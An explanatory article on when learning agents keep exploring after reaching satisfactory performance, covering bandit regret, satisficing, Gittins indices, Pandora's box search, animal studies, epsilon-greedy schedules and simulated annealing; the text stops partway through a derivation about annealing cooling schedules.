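# Whether AI agents keep exploring once performance is satisfactory

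## What is exploration, and when is performance satisfactory?

In the study of decision-making and machine learning, exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal, and exploitation means choosing the action that currently looks best. Any agent that learns by acting has to divide its choices between the two, whether it is an animal looking for food, a doctor comparing treatments or a computer program. The case for exploring is obvious at the start, when the agent knows almost nothing, but it becomes harder to judge once the agent has found something that works tolerably well.

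An AI agent, meaning a program that takes actions and observes the results, may stop exploring because a schedule has run out, because nothing looks unfamiliar any more, or because its result counts as good enough. In each case it then repeats the same behavior, so an observer can't tell which reason applies until someone raises the standard. Then only an agent that stopped because its result was good enough has a reason to start exploring again.

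### The bandit problem and regret

The usual model for this trade-off is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, but Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, trace the model to work on medical trials in the 1930s. A doctor has several treatments for one symptom and does not know how well each works. She treats patients one after another and uses each result to choose the next treatment. She wants to heal as many patients as possible, including the ones she learns from, so she should neither run a long neutral comparison nor give everyone whatever happened to work on the first patient.

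For example, suppose an agent chooses among three arms that succeed 50%, 70% and 80% of the time. The agent is not given these rates and observes only whether each choice succeeds (a reward of 1) or fails (a reward of 0).

Regret is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $X_t$ is the reward from choice number $t$, the regret after $T$ choices is

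$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The same quantity can be counted arm by arm: for each arm, take its gap to the best arm, multiply by the expected number of times the agent chose it, and add up the results.

An agent that has settled on the 70% arm loses $0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1$ successes per choice. This loss grows without limit, reaching 10 successes after 100 choices and 1,000 after 10,000.

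An agent can easily settle on a worse arm. Suppose it tries each arm once and from then on always picks the arm with the highest average so far. The 80% arm has a 20% chance of failing its single trial, which leaves its average at zero. If either of the other arms succeeds on its trial, that arm's average will always stay above zero, so the agent will never try the 80% arm again and never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. The chance of this is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.3)$, or 17%.

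Regret keeps growing even under a good strategy. Kaufmann and Garivier describe a 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins, which shows that any strategy that performs well across a class of bandit problems must keep choosing each inferior arm, with the number of those choices growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of $T$. For the three arms here, their formula gives a regret of about $4.9 \ln T$ in the long run. At that rate, multiplying the number of choices by ten adds about 11 lost successes, whatever the starting number, while for the agent stuck on the 70% arm it multiplies the loss by ten. Judged by regret, then, an agent should explore less often over time but never stop.

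So far, a success in the distant future has counted as much as a success now. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written $\gamma$, makes later rewards count less by multiplying the value of a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. The loss of 0.1 per choice then adds up to $0.1/(1-\gamma)$ over an endless future. This total equals one immediate success when $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten when $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that discounts heavily therefore loses very little by staying on the 70% arm.

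### Measuring against a target

Now give the agent a target, a level of performance that counts as good enough, and set it at 65%. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, define a kind of regret for this case. Each choice costs the agent the amount by which the chosen arm's average falls short of the target $M$, and an arm at or above the target costs nothing:

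$$\text{shortfall of arm } a = \max\{M - \mu_a,\ 0\}.$$

Satisficing regret is the sum of these shortfalls. (Their full definition also excuses an agent that is already confident enough that its choice meets the target.)

| Arm | Regret per choice | Shortfall below a 65% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |

The regret of the agent on the 70% arm therefore grows without limit, while its satisficing regret stops growing once it settles on that arm. Its behaviour is a failure by the first measure and faultless by the second. Further observation can't show which measure is right, because that depends on what the agent is for.

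Reverdy and colleagues note that the shortfall equals ordinary regret when the target is the average of the best arm. An agent on the 70% arm again loses 0.1 per choice if the target is 80%, and 0.05 if it is 75%. The shortfall therefore depends a lot on where the target comes from.

They also point out that an agent cannot compute its regret, because regret is measured against the best arm and the agent does not know which arm that is. An agent can know its target, but it still has to learn from noisy results whether an arm meets it.

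### Simon's satisficing

The idea of settling for a target goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of the 1950s described a decision-maker who knows the available alternatives, can work out their consequences, and picks the best. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when a decision is at all complex. He proposed a much simpler scale on which outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, divided by what psychologists called the aspiration level. The chooser examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one.

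Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive in sequence, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon answered the objection that any sensible seller would take $25,000 over $16,000, even if both were very satisfactory, by pointing out that the seller may never have both offers at once.

In an appendix he worked out that a perfectly rational seller would set each day's acceptance price equal to the sum they could expect to get if the house did not sell that day. This requires practically complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers they receive, until one is high enough to accept. Both sellers refuse some offers and then accept one, so a neighbour watching could not tell that they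 had set their acceptance prices in different ways.

According to Reverdy and colleagues, Simon combined "satisfy" and "suffice" into "satisficing" in a 1956 paper and illustrated it with a mathematical model of foraging. Satisficing means seeking an option that meets a target instead of the best option. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described this paper and one other as first steps towards a theory centred on search and satisficing. In that theory, the search ends as soon as the decision-maker finds an alternative that meets the aspiration level. This appealed to Simon because it spares the decision-maker from estimating the cost and return of further search, which nobody can do in a complicated situation.

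An agent that stops searching may not stop for good, because in the 1955 paper the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this a vague principle. He also allowed for a different adjustment, in which easy success narrows the set of alternatives the chooser considers and difficulty widens it. For an agent that is already doing well, the two adjustments have opposite effects on exploration. An agent that comfortably beats its 65% target might raise the target to 75%, so that the 70% arm is no longer satisfactory and the search resumes. Or it might stop considering the 80% arm. Simon thought that organisms would differ in which adjustment dominates, so his account does not predict whether success leads to more exploration or less.

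Researchers also dispute whether satisficing is inferior to optimizing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research and concluded that it depends on the environment. Satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the alternatives, possible outcomes and probabilities are all known, but it can do better than more complex strategies when nobody can determine the best action. The three-arm problem is closer to the first case, because the agent has a complete list of arms and lacks only the probabilities. Someone asked to speed up a slow database has no such list and may have no way to identify the best option.

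### Three things that "satisfactory" can mean

Simon's seller has a price in mind, which makes "satisfactory" easy to define. With AI agents the word covers at least three situations.

In the simplest sense, performance is satisfactory when the agent meets a stated target. For example, the target might be 65% and the arm's true average above that. This can be true without the agent knowing it.

People also call performance satisfactory when scores have stopped rising, because they take a flat training curve to mean that the system has learned all it is going to learn. But scores can also level off well below the target, as they do for an agent that always chooses the 50% arm. The plateau may even be the result of the agent having stopped exploring, in which case it can't be the reason the agent stopped.

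Finally, the agent may judge the task done and submit its answer or report that the work is complete. This judgement rests on the evidence the agent has gathered, and small samples can mislead. Ten tries of the 50% arm will produce seven or more successes about one time in six, and an agent that takes this result at face value would conclude that it has cleared 65%. Ten tries of the 80% arm will produce six or fewer about one time in eight, and the same agent would then reject its best option.

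The evidence needed to show that an agent "stopped exploring once it was doing well enough" therefore depends on what "well enough" means. If it means reaching a stated target, we need to know the target and the true quality of the option the agent chose. If it means that scores levelled off, we need the record of scores and some idea of what the agent was still trying while they stayed level. If it means that the agent judged the task complete, we need to know what made it stop.

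### Where an AI agent can explore

Most current AI agents are built on language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine how probable each possible next piece is. Such an agent can explore in three different places.

One is training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, and the training program scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Exploration here means variety among the attempts. If no attempt tries the 80% arm, training can't reinforce choosing it. What the model learns stays in its weights after training.

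A common gauge of this variety is policy entropy. A policy is the rule that gives the probability $\pi(a)$ of each action $a$ in a given situation, and its entropy is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a).$$

An agent that picks each of the three arms a third of the time has an entropy of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. One that picks a favourite 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two has an entropy of about 0.39. An agent with zero entropy always does the same thing in the same situation. Entropy can fall fast and early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

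However, entropy measures how spread out an agent's choices are, which is not quite the same as exploration. An agent that always picks arms uniformly at random has the highest possible entropy but never uses what it learns. Kaufmann and Garivier describe index policies, which compute a score for each arm from the results so far and choose the arm with the highest score. Given the same history and a fixed rule for ties, such a policy always makes the same choice, so its entropy is zero at every step. It still explores, because rarely tried arms can get the highest score.

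The agent can also explore over repeated choices within one conversation, when its weights no longer change. Suppose a user asks a model which of three headlines to show each new visitor and reports every click. The model explores when it recommends a headline with a poor or short record to test it further. That record exists only in the conversation, so what the agent learned is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves the record.

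The last place an agent can explore is within a single task, as it searches for a solution. An agent repairing a broken program may try several fixes before handing one in. Failed attempts take time and computing power, but usually only the final version counts. This is closer to what Kaufmann and Garivier call best arm identification, where the aim is to find the best option and rewards along the way do not matter. Their example is a company that tests versions of its website for a while and then uses the winner for everyone. Such a test can run for a fixed time, whatever the results, or until the evidence brings the risk of picking the wrong version below a chosen level.

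A model that explores in one of these places may not explore in another. Suppose a model learned through trial and error in training to press the left button because it controlled the 80% arm. If the arms are shuffled in a new conversation, the model will still prefer the left button, and will find the 80% arm only if it tests the buttons again. Conversely, a model with very low policy entropy may follow an instruction to press each button ten times and compare the results, since following a plan takes no randomness. Given a programming task, the same model may submit the first version that runs.

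## When is it rational to stop looking for something better?

Whether an agent that is doing well should keep looking depends on its objective and its environment. If an agent on the 70% arm will go on choosing forever and every success counts the same, it should never completely give up the other arms. If later successes count for less, even the best possible strategy can leave it on the 70% arm for good. If each look reduces the agent's total reward and it can keep the best option it has found, it can calculate how good an option must be for it to stop looking. If the arms can change, an agent that was right to settle may have to start looking again.

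### An endless future without discounting

The Lai-Robbins theorem says how often an agent must return to an arm that looks worse. Write $N_a(T)$ for the number of times the agent tries arm $a$ in $T$ choices. For every arm with an average $\mu_a$ below the best average $\mu^*$,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

In the long run, then, the agent needs at least about $\ln T$ divided by $d$ tries of the worse arm. The quantity $d$ is the divergence between the two arms, which measures how much evidence a single try gives, on average, that the arm's rate is $\mu_a$ and not $\mu^*$. For arms that either succeed or fail, it is

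$$d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The table applies this to the three-arm example, where the best arm succeeds 80% of the time.

| Arm | Divergence from the 80% arm | Tries in 10,000 choices | Tries in 1,000,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.223 | 41 | 62 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 327 | 490 |

The agent has to try the 70% arm many more times than the 50% arm because it is harder to tell apart from the best one. The agent picks the 70% arm about once every 31 choices during the first 10,000, but only about once every 6,000 over the next 990,000.

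Kaufmann and Garivier explain where the logarithm comes from by comparing the real problem with an imaginary one in which the 70% arm succeeds slightly more than 80% of the time. A good strategy would have to choose that arm almost always in the imaginary problem and very rarely in the real one. Because the problems differ only in that arm, the agent has to try it to tell which problem it is in. If the agent gave up on the arm after a fixed number of tries, it would have a fixed chance of being wrong, and its expected loss would grow in proportion to $T$. To prevent this, it needs evidence against the arm at odds of roughly $T$ to 1. Improving the odds by a factor of ten takes about 82 tries of the 70% arm, so the agent needs about 82 more tries each time $T$ grows tenfold.

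The theorem covers only strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem in the class. Without this condition, an agent that always presses the third button would be a counterexample. It never explores and has no regret when the third button controls the 80% arm, but it does terribly if someone shuffles the arms.

The bound also applies in the limit of very large $T$, so 327 is a guide and not a strict minimum. If the second-best arm succeeded 79% of the time, the formula would give almost 30,000 tries of that arm, more than the 10,000 choices available. An agent that settled on that arm by mistake would lose only 100 successes over all 10,000 choices.

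Most real tasks end, which changes when it is rational to stop exploring. On the last choice, the agent should pick the arm that looks best, because no later choice can use new information. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, worked backwards from the last choice to compute the strategy with the highest expected number of successes, assuming that every success rate is equally likely at the outset. For arms of 70% and 90%, this strategy's expected regret did not rise as the number of choices went from 660 to 1,200. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the limit as $T$ goes to infinity.

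An agent that knows when its choices will end could also explore for a fixed period and then commit to one arm. Jacko cites a 2003 result by Cheng, Su and Berry for an agent that divides its first $N$ choices evenly between two arms and then uses whichever has done better. Under the same assumption about success rates, the best $N$ approaches $\sqrt{2T}$, or about 141 of 10,000 choices. Jacko also compared two designs that began with the same exploratory rule. One then committed to an arm permanently, while the other could switch if the chosen arm's average fell below the other arm's. The design that could switch did better, but the two exploratory phases also differed in length, so the freedom to switch may not explain the whole difference.

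### Discounting and incomplete learning

With a discount factor below 1, information that helps only in the distant future has little value now. Gittins and Jones found in 1974 that a simple strategy is optimal in this case. The agent computes a number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, from that arm's record alone, and chooses the arm with the highest index.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the underlying idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index of an arm is the guaranteed reward per choice that would make the agent indifferent between taking the guarantee and trying the arm, given that it may switch to the guarantee later. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the same number as an average discounted reward per play, up to the best moment to quit:

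$$G = \sup_{\tau\ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t X_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of plays before quitting, which may depend on the results. An uncertain arm usually has an index above its expected reward because the agent can quit if the arm turns out badly and stay if it turns out well.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 knows that one arm succeeds 70% of the time. A second arm either works, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, or is broken and never succeeds. The agent starts 90% sure that the second arm works. A single success would prove that it does, and the agent would then stay with it forever.

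Let $p$ be the current probability that the arm works. The quitting rule that gives the highest average is to leave if the next try fails and otherwise stay forever. The next try succeeds with probability $0.8p$, and the agent then gets 1 for that success plus a future worth $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, so the numerator of the index is $0.8p \times 8.2 = 6.56p$. The denominator counts the next try for certain and, with probability $0.8p$, all later tries, which have a discounted total of 9. The index is therefore $6.56p/(1+7.2p)$.

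| Results so far | Probability that the arm works | Probability that the next try succeeds | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 0.79 |
| One failure | 64% | 51% | 0.75 |
| Two failures | 26% | 21% | 0.60 |

After one failure, the next try has only a 51% chance of success, much worse than the 70% available elsewhere. The agent tries again anyway, because a success would be so informative. After a second failure, the index is 0.60 and the agent moves to the 70% arm. Results from that arm give no information about the one it left, so the index stays at 0.60 and the agent never goes back.

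If the second arm does work, it has a $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%, chance of failing on both of its first two tries. In those runs, an optimal agent abandons the better arm for good. Its reasoning is still correct, because one more try would reduce its expected discounted total from 7 successes to about 6.7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would stop after the third failure and lose the better arm in 0.8% of runs. With a factor of 0.999, it would stop after the fifth and lose the better arm in about one in 3,000 runs.

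Economists call this incomplete learning, meaning that the agent may never find out which arm is best, however long it keeps choosing. According to Jacko, Rothschild proved in 1974 that this can happen to an optimal agent with two success-or-failure arms, and Banks and Sundaram showed in 1992 that it can also happen with more general rewards if the agent starts with a finite list of possibilities. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof for discounted bandit problems more generally.

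Discounting doesn't always have this effect outside the bandit problem. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied a decision-maker who can give up some reward now to learn about an unknown process. They showed that under general conditions the decision-maker's beliefs eventually settle, though not necessarily on the truth. Learning everything is optimal in only some of these problems.

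Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, showed that as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal strategy for success-or-failure arms approaches a "rule of least failures", under a mild condition on the agent's initial beliefs. The agent chooses the arm that has failed least often and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. Any arm that sometimes fails will eventually have more failures than its rivals, which sends the agent back to them. So the agent keeps testing every such arm and learns which one is best.

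However, an agent that followed this rule forever would make poor use of what it learned. An 80% arm fails once every 5 tries on average and a 70% arm once every 3.3, so keeping their failures level means giving 40% of all choices to the worse arm. The agent would lose an average of 0.04 successes per choice indefinitely, and its total loss would eventually far exceed the logarithmic regret that Lai and Robbins showed to be achievable. The rule describes optimal behavior only in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. With a discount factor just below 1, the optimal agent follows it only at first. Jacko reports that Kelly described three stages, in which the agent gathers information by this rule, gradually departs from it, and finally always chooses the same arm.

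### Paying for each look

Often a searcher must pay to inspect each option but benefits only from the one it finally picks, like someone who pays for a survey of each house before buying one. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a model of this kind, known as Pandora's box. Each closed box has its own known opening cost and known distribution of possible rewards. The agent opens as many boxes as it likes, one at a time, and then keeps one reward.

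Suppose the best reward found so far is $G$. Another look helps only if the new reward $v$ is higher, and then only by the difference. The look is worth its cost $c$ as long as the expected improvement is greater than $c$, so the agent should be indifferent at the value of $G$ that solves

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-G,\,0)] = c.$$

This is the box's reservation value. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the left side is

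$$\int_G^1 (v-G)\,dv = \frac{(1-G)^2}{2},$$

which gives $G = 1-\sqrt{2c}$. At a cost of 0.02 per look, the reservation value is 0.8. An agent holding 0.7 should look again, because the expected improvement is 0.045. An agent holding 0.85 should stop, because it is only about 0.011.

With an unlimited supply of such boxes, each look has a 20% chance of beating 0.8, so the search takes five looks on average. The agent ends up with 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.1 for the looks leaves 0.8, the reservation value. The agent only needs to plan one look ahead. Its best find can never get worse, so if another look isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later.

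When the boxes differ, Weitzman's rule is to open the one with the highest reservation value and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Scully and Terenin treat the reservation value as a simple case of the Gittins index. In their example, the agent already holds a reward of 10, and two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. The first contains 14 with probability one half and the second contains 18 with probability one fifth; otherwise each is empty.

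An agent that already has 10 should keep looking, even though the boxes taken alone are worth only 6 and 2.6 on average after their costs, because it keeps the 10 if a box is empty. Opening only the first box would raise its expected total by 1, and opening only the second would raise it by 0.6. The agent should still start with the second box, which gives an expected total of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first. The second box is less likely to contain a prize, but the agent can still open the first if the second is empty. The reservation values, 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, give this order.

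The gap here is small, but Scully and Terenin note that in other examples an agent that looks only one step ahead can do arbitrarily worse than the best strategy.

This is the only case so far in which stopping because a result is good enough is exactly optimal. The reservation value works like Simon's aspiration level, and the agent derives it much as his perfectly rational house seller does. A settled agent should resume its search if the reservation value rises above the result it accepted. For example, if the cost of a look fell from 0.02 to 0.005, the reservation value would rise to 0.9, and an agent that had stopped at 0.85 should start again.

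Like Simon's rational seller, the agent has to know the distribution of rewards in advance. If it believes that rewards go up to 1 when they stop at 0.75, it will open every box looking for a 0.8 that doesn't exist, losing some reward each time.

### When the options change

The Gittins index and Weitzman's rule both assume that an option stays as it is while the agent is doing something else. That is why the agent in the earlier example could leave a possibly broken arm forever. Now suppose that a broken arm has a 1% chance of being repaired before each choice. After two failures the agent thinks there is a 26% chance that the arm works, but this probability rises while the agent is away. Without repairs, the arm was worth trying whenever the probability was above 46%, and it would pass that level again after 31 choices. (The exact cutoff is somewhat different when repairs are possible,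 since the agent can also gain by waiting.)

Restless bandit problems, in which arms change even when the agent doesn't choose them, are harder to solve. Jacko describes an index that Whittle proposed for them in 1988, which equals the Gittins index when only chosen arms change. Whittle acknowledged that choosing the arms with the highest indices would not always be optimal. He conjectured that it becomes close to optimal when there are many arms and the agent chooses a fixed fraction of them at each step. Weber and Weiss proved this in 1990 under some technical conditions.

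A settled agent can notice some changes without exploring. If its 80% arm drops to 60%, it will see about 30 successes in the next 50 tries instead of 40, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. But if the 70% arm improves to 90%, the rewards from the 80% arm stay the same, so the agent can discover the improvement only by trying that 70% arm.

An agent that averages all its past results would be slow to notice that an arm had improved, even if it kept exploring. After a million choices on the Lai-Robbins schedule, it has tried the 70% arm about 490 times and is trying it about once every 28,000 choices. If that arm now improves to 90%, the agent needs another 490 tries before the arm's average passes 80%.

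Two common kinds of bandit algorithm avoid this by forgetting. A sliding-window algorithm uses only the most recent results, for example those from the last 1,000 choices. A discounted algorithm keeps everything but gives older results less weight, multiplying the weight by a factor such as 0.999 at every step. A result from 1,000 choices ago then counts about 37% as much as a new one. (This factor shrinks the influence of the past, whereas the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the value of the future.)

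Forgetting also makes the agent explore again. With a window of 1,000 choices, the agent has no record of an arm it hasn't tried within that window, so an algorithm that tests unknown arms will test it again. Exploration therefore never fades away, however well the agent is doing.

This wastes many choices if nothing changes. If the agent treated every 1,000 choices as a fresh problem, the Lai-Robbins formula would, as a rough guide, give about 245 tries of the 70% arm in each period, or nearly a quarter of all choices. With periods of 10,000 choices, it would give 327 tries, or about 3%, but the agent might keep using outdated results for ten times as long. The right period length depends on how often the arms change, which the agent may not know.

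An agent can also look for signs of change and discard its old results only when it finds one, instead of forgetting them at a steady rate. This takes less exploration while nothing is changing. The agent still has to try the other arms now and then, because it can detect changes only in the arms it tries.

Continual reinforcement learning addresses the same problem for agents that must learn what to do in many different situations. Because the tasks or surroundings keep changing, the agent has no final policy to settle on and is judged on its performance throughout. An agent that has stopped exploring may keep behaving in ways that suit conditions that no longer exist.

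### People and animals that keep deviating

People and animals live in changing environments, so one might expect them to keep trying alternatives even in a task they have mastered. Mriganka Sur's neuroscience laboratory at MIT reported evidence for this in *Global to local influences on temporal expectation in marmosets and humans* (2025).

Orenstein (2025) describes the experiment in an article for MIT's Picower Institute. Three people and two marmosets (small monkeys) watched an image that stayed on a screen for a varying length of time. They had to respond as quickly as possible when it disappeared, but not before. The marmosets received juice for a successful response. The time on screen had an upper limit, so the longer an image had lasted, the more likely it was to disappear soon. All the subjects learned this pattern and responded faster after longer waits.

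Even so, the previous trial continued to affect them. They responded a little faster after a short image and a little more slowly after a long one, though the previous duration was no reason to depart from the pattern they had learned. The researchers suggested that this persistence may reflect exploration. Sur said exploration could be useful because the rules of a task may change and because there may be something better than what one already has. He also said that someone who wants to maximize reward should never deviate after finding the perfect solution, but this is true only if they know the solution is perfect.

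This behaviour probably isn't exploration in the sense of choosing an action for what it may reveal. Subjects who wait for the image to disappear see how long it lasted whether they respond quickly or slowly, so a slower response gives them no extra information about the timing. The effect looks more like continued learning with too much weight on the latest trial. An agent that learned from a short sliding window of trials would behave the same way without exploring. In the researchers' model, subjects update their expectations after each trial, which fits this reading. The study had only five subjects, so it also can't show how common the effect is.

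An earlier study from the same laboratory is closer to a bandit problem, because the animals chose between two actions. Le, Yildirim and colleagues trained 21 mice to turn a wheel left or right (*Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, 2023). One direction always produced a reward and the other never did. The directions swapped roles without warning after 15 to 25 trials, provided that the mouse had chosen correctly on at least 75% of the last 15.

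The best strategy is to repeat a rewarded turn and switch after an unrewarded one, which gives a success rate of 93% to 96%. After 30 training sessions, the mice averaged only 62%. They were slow to switch, averaging 1.9 errors at the start of a block, compared with one under the best strategy. They also went back to the unrewarded direction after switching, and even in the last ten trials of a block they were right only 79% of the time.

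Under the rules of the task, checking the other direction was useless to these mice, even though their environment changed. Whenever turning one way stopped earning a reward, turning the other way started to, so a mouse that kept turning the rewarded way would notice every change after one error. A mouse that hadn't worked this out might have had good reason to check.

Le and colleagues found that the mice mixed several strategies within a session. Some stretches looked like trial-and-error learning, which the researchers call exploratory, others looked like inference about which direction was currently rewarded, and some choices were close to random. Success rates at the end of training ranged from 30% to 76% across mice, so at least some of them had probably not mastered the task. Their errors could come from incomplete learning or lapses as easily as from a habit of testing alternatives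 after success.

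## Do annealing and random restarts depend on how well the agent is doing?

Le and colleagues had to infer from a mouse's choices why it tried the unrewarded direction, but we can read a computer program's rule for exploring directly. The most common rules make exploration depend on how long the program has been running, not on its score. Annealing, which lowers the randomness of a search as it proceeds, normally works this way. A random restart, which begins the search again from a new random starting point, depends on performance only if the program checks whether a result is good enough.

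### Epsilon-greedy schedules

The best-known rule is epsilon-greedy choice. At each step the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1, an agent that has correctly identified the 80% arm still picks an arm at random once every ten choices on average. Random picks succeed 67% of the time, so the agent loses about 133 successes in every 10,000 choices for as long as it runs.

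Programmers therefore often lower $\varepsilon$ over time, but if they lower it too fast, the agent stops exploring altogether. Two possible schedules are $\varepsilon = 1/t$ and $\varepsilon = 1/t^2$, where $t$ is the step number. For each schedule, the expected number of exploratory steps is the sum of $\varepsilon$ over all steps.

| Steps so far | Exploratory steps with $1/t$ | Exploratory steps with $1/t^2$ |
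|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1.6 |

The sum of $1/t$ grows without limit. The sum of $1/t^2$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so an agent with $\varepsilon = 1/t^2$ eventually explores for the last time. This usually happens early, since the chance of any exploration after step 100 is about 1%. With $\varepsilon = 1/t$, the agent at any step has a 90% chance of exploring again before the step count grows tenfold.

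In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) set out two conditions for an agent to explore forever and still end up behaving well. The agent must take every action infinitely often in every situation it meets infinitely often, and its choices must become greedy in the limit. They showed that epsilon-greedy choice meets both conditions if $\varepsilon = c/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in situation $s$ and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

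The agent has to keep a separate count for each situation. Suppose a robot reaches a certain room only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If $\varepsilon$ is $1/t$ everywhere, the robot's chances of exploring there are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, which is the $1/t^2$ schedule again. The robot keeps coming back to the room but eventually stops trying anything new there. If $\varepsilon$ is $c/n(s)$ instead, the chances are $c$, $c/2$, $c/3$ and $c/4$, and their sum grows without limit.

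Choices have to become greedy because some agents learn from the actions they actually take. Singh and colleagues studied one such algorithm, SARSA(0), which estimates the value of an action from the reward that follows and the estimated value of the next action the agent takes. If that next action is random and bad, the estimate goes down. A robot that sometimes acts at random will therefore learn to avoid places where a random action is dangerous, even if the best route goes through them. Its estimates approach the values of the best possible behaviour only if the random actions fade away. Singh and colleagues proved that the estimates do approach those values under the two conditions, if the agent stores a separate estimate for every action in every situation.

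But "infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. With $\varepsilon = 1/t$ and three arms, the agent takes 9.8 exploratory steps on average in 10,000 choices, or about 3.3 random tries per arm. Suppose the 80% arm failed its first try and the agent settled on the 70% arm. The 80% arm now needs at least three successes in a row to bring its average above 70%. It will get only about three tries in 10,000 choices, and the chance that all three succeed is 51%. By comparison, the Lai-Robbins formula gives the 70% arm 327 tries over the same period when the 80% arm is the favourite. The schedule therefore ensures that the agent will eventually correct its mistake, but this may take far longer than the agent will be in use.

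Neither $1/t$ nor $c/n(s)$ includes reward. An agent that found the 80% arm at once and an agent stuck on the 50% arm have the same $\varepsilon$ at step 10,000, which is more exploration than the first agent needs and much too little for the second. Deciding that 65% was no longer good enough would not make either agent explore more.

Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off between fading and persistent exploration. An agent whose exploration fades can come to act optimally but adapts more and more slowly to change, whereas one that keeps exploring can stay adaptable forever but will always take some actions that are worse than the best ones. They also point out that their proof for persistent exploration requires the learning rate, which sets how far each new result moves an estimate, to shrink towards zero. In the limit, such an agent still takes exploratory actions but learns nothing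 from them, so counting its unusual actions would wrongly suggest that it was still looking for something better.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a method for finding one good solution among many, such as a short route through a list of cities. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, credit it to Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1983) and Cerny (1985). The method imitates a solid that cools slowly and ends up, once frozen, in an arrangement with the lowest possible energy. Each solution has a cost, here the length of the route, and the program starts from any solution and repeats four steps:

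1. Pick a random neighbour of the current solution, for example the same route with two cities swapped.
2. If the neighbour costs no more than the current solution, move to it.
3. If the neighbour costs more by an amount $D$, move to it with probability $\exp(-D/T)$ and otherwise stay.
4. Set the temperature $T$ for the next step according to a cooling schedule fixed in advance.

In the third step, the program has a 37% chance of accepting a neighbour that is worse by 1 when the temperature is 1, and a 1.8% chance when it is 0.25. When the temperature is near zero, the program accepts almost only improvements.

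Suppose there are only three solutions in a row, with costs of 1, 2 and 0. A program that accepted only improvements could never leave the first, because its only neighbour is worse. Annealing can reach the best solution, but it first has to accept a cost increase of 1. This takes about 3 attempts on average at a temperature of 1 and about 55 at 0.25.

Performance affects this procedure only through $D$, the difference between two costs. At the same temperature, a program at a good solution will move less than one at a bad solution, because more of the neighbouring solutions are much worse. But the absolute level of the cost makes no difference. If someone added 1,000 km to every route, the program would make the same moves with the same probabilities. It has no threshold for a short enough route, and the temperature falls at the same rate whether the current route is excellent or terrible.

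How slowly must the temperature fall for the program to be sure of reaching the best solution? Hajek gave the exact condition in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) for schedules of the form

$$T(t) = \frac{c}{\log(1+t)}.$$

The probability that the program is at a best solution at step $t$ approaches 1 if and only if $c$ is at least as large as the depth of the deepest trap. A trap is a local minimum that is not one of the best solutions. From a local minimum, the program cannot reach a lower-cost solution without first accepting a rise in cost. A trap's depth is the smallest rise in cost that the program has to accept to reach a best solution. In the row of three solutions, the only trap has a depth of 1.

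The reason is the same as in the comparison between $1/t$ and $1/t^2$. Under this schedule, the chance of accepting a rise of $D$ at step $t$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{D \log(1+t)}{c}\right) = \frac{1}{(1+t)^{D/c}}.$$

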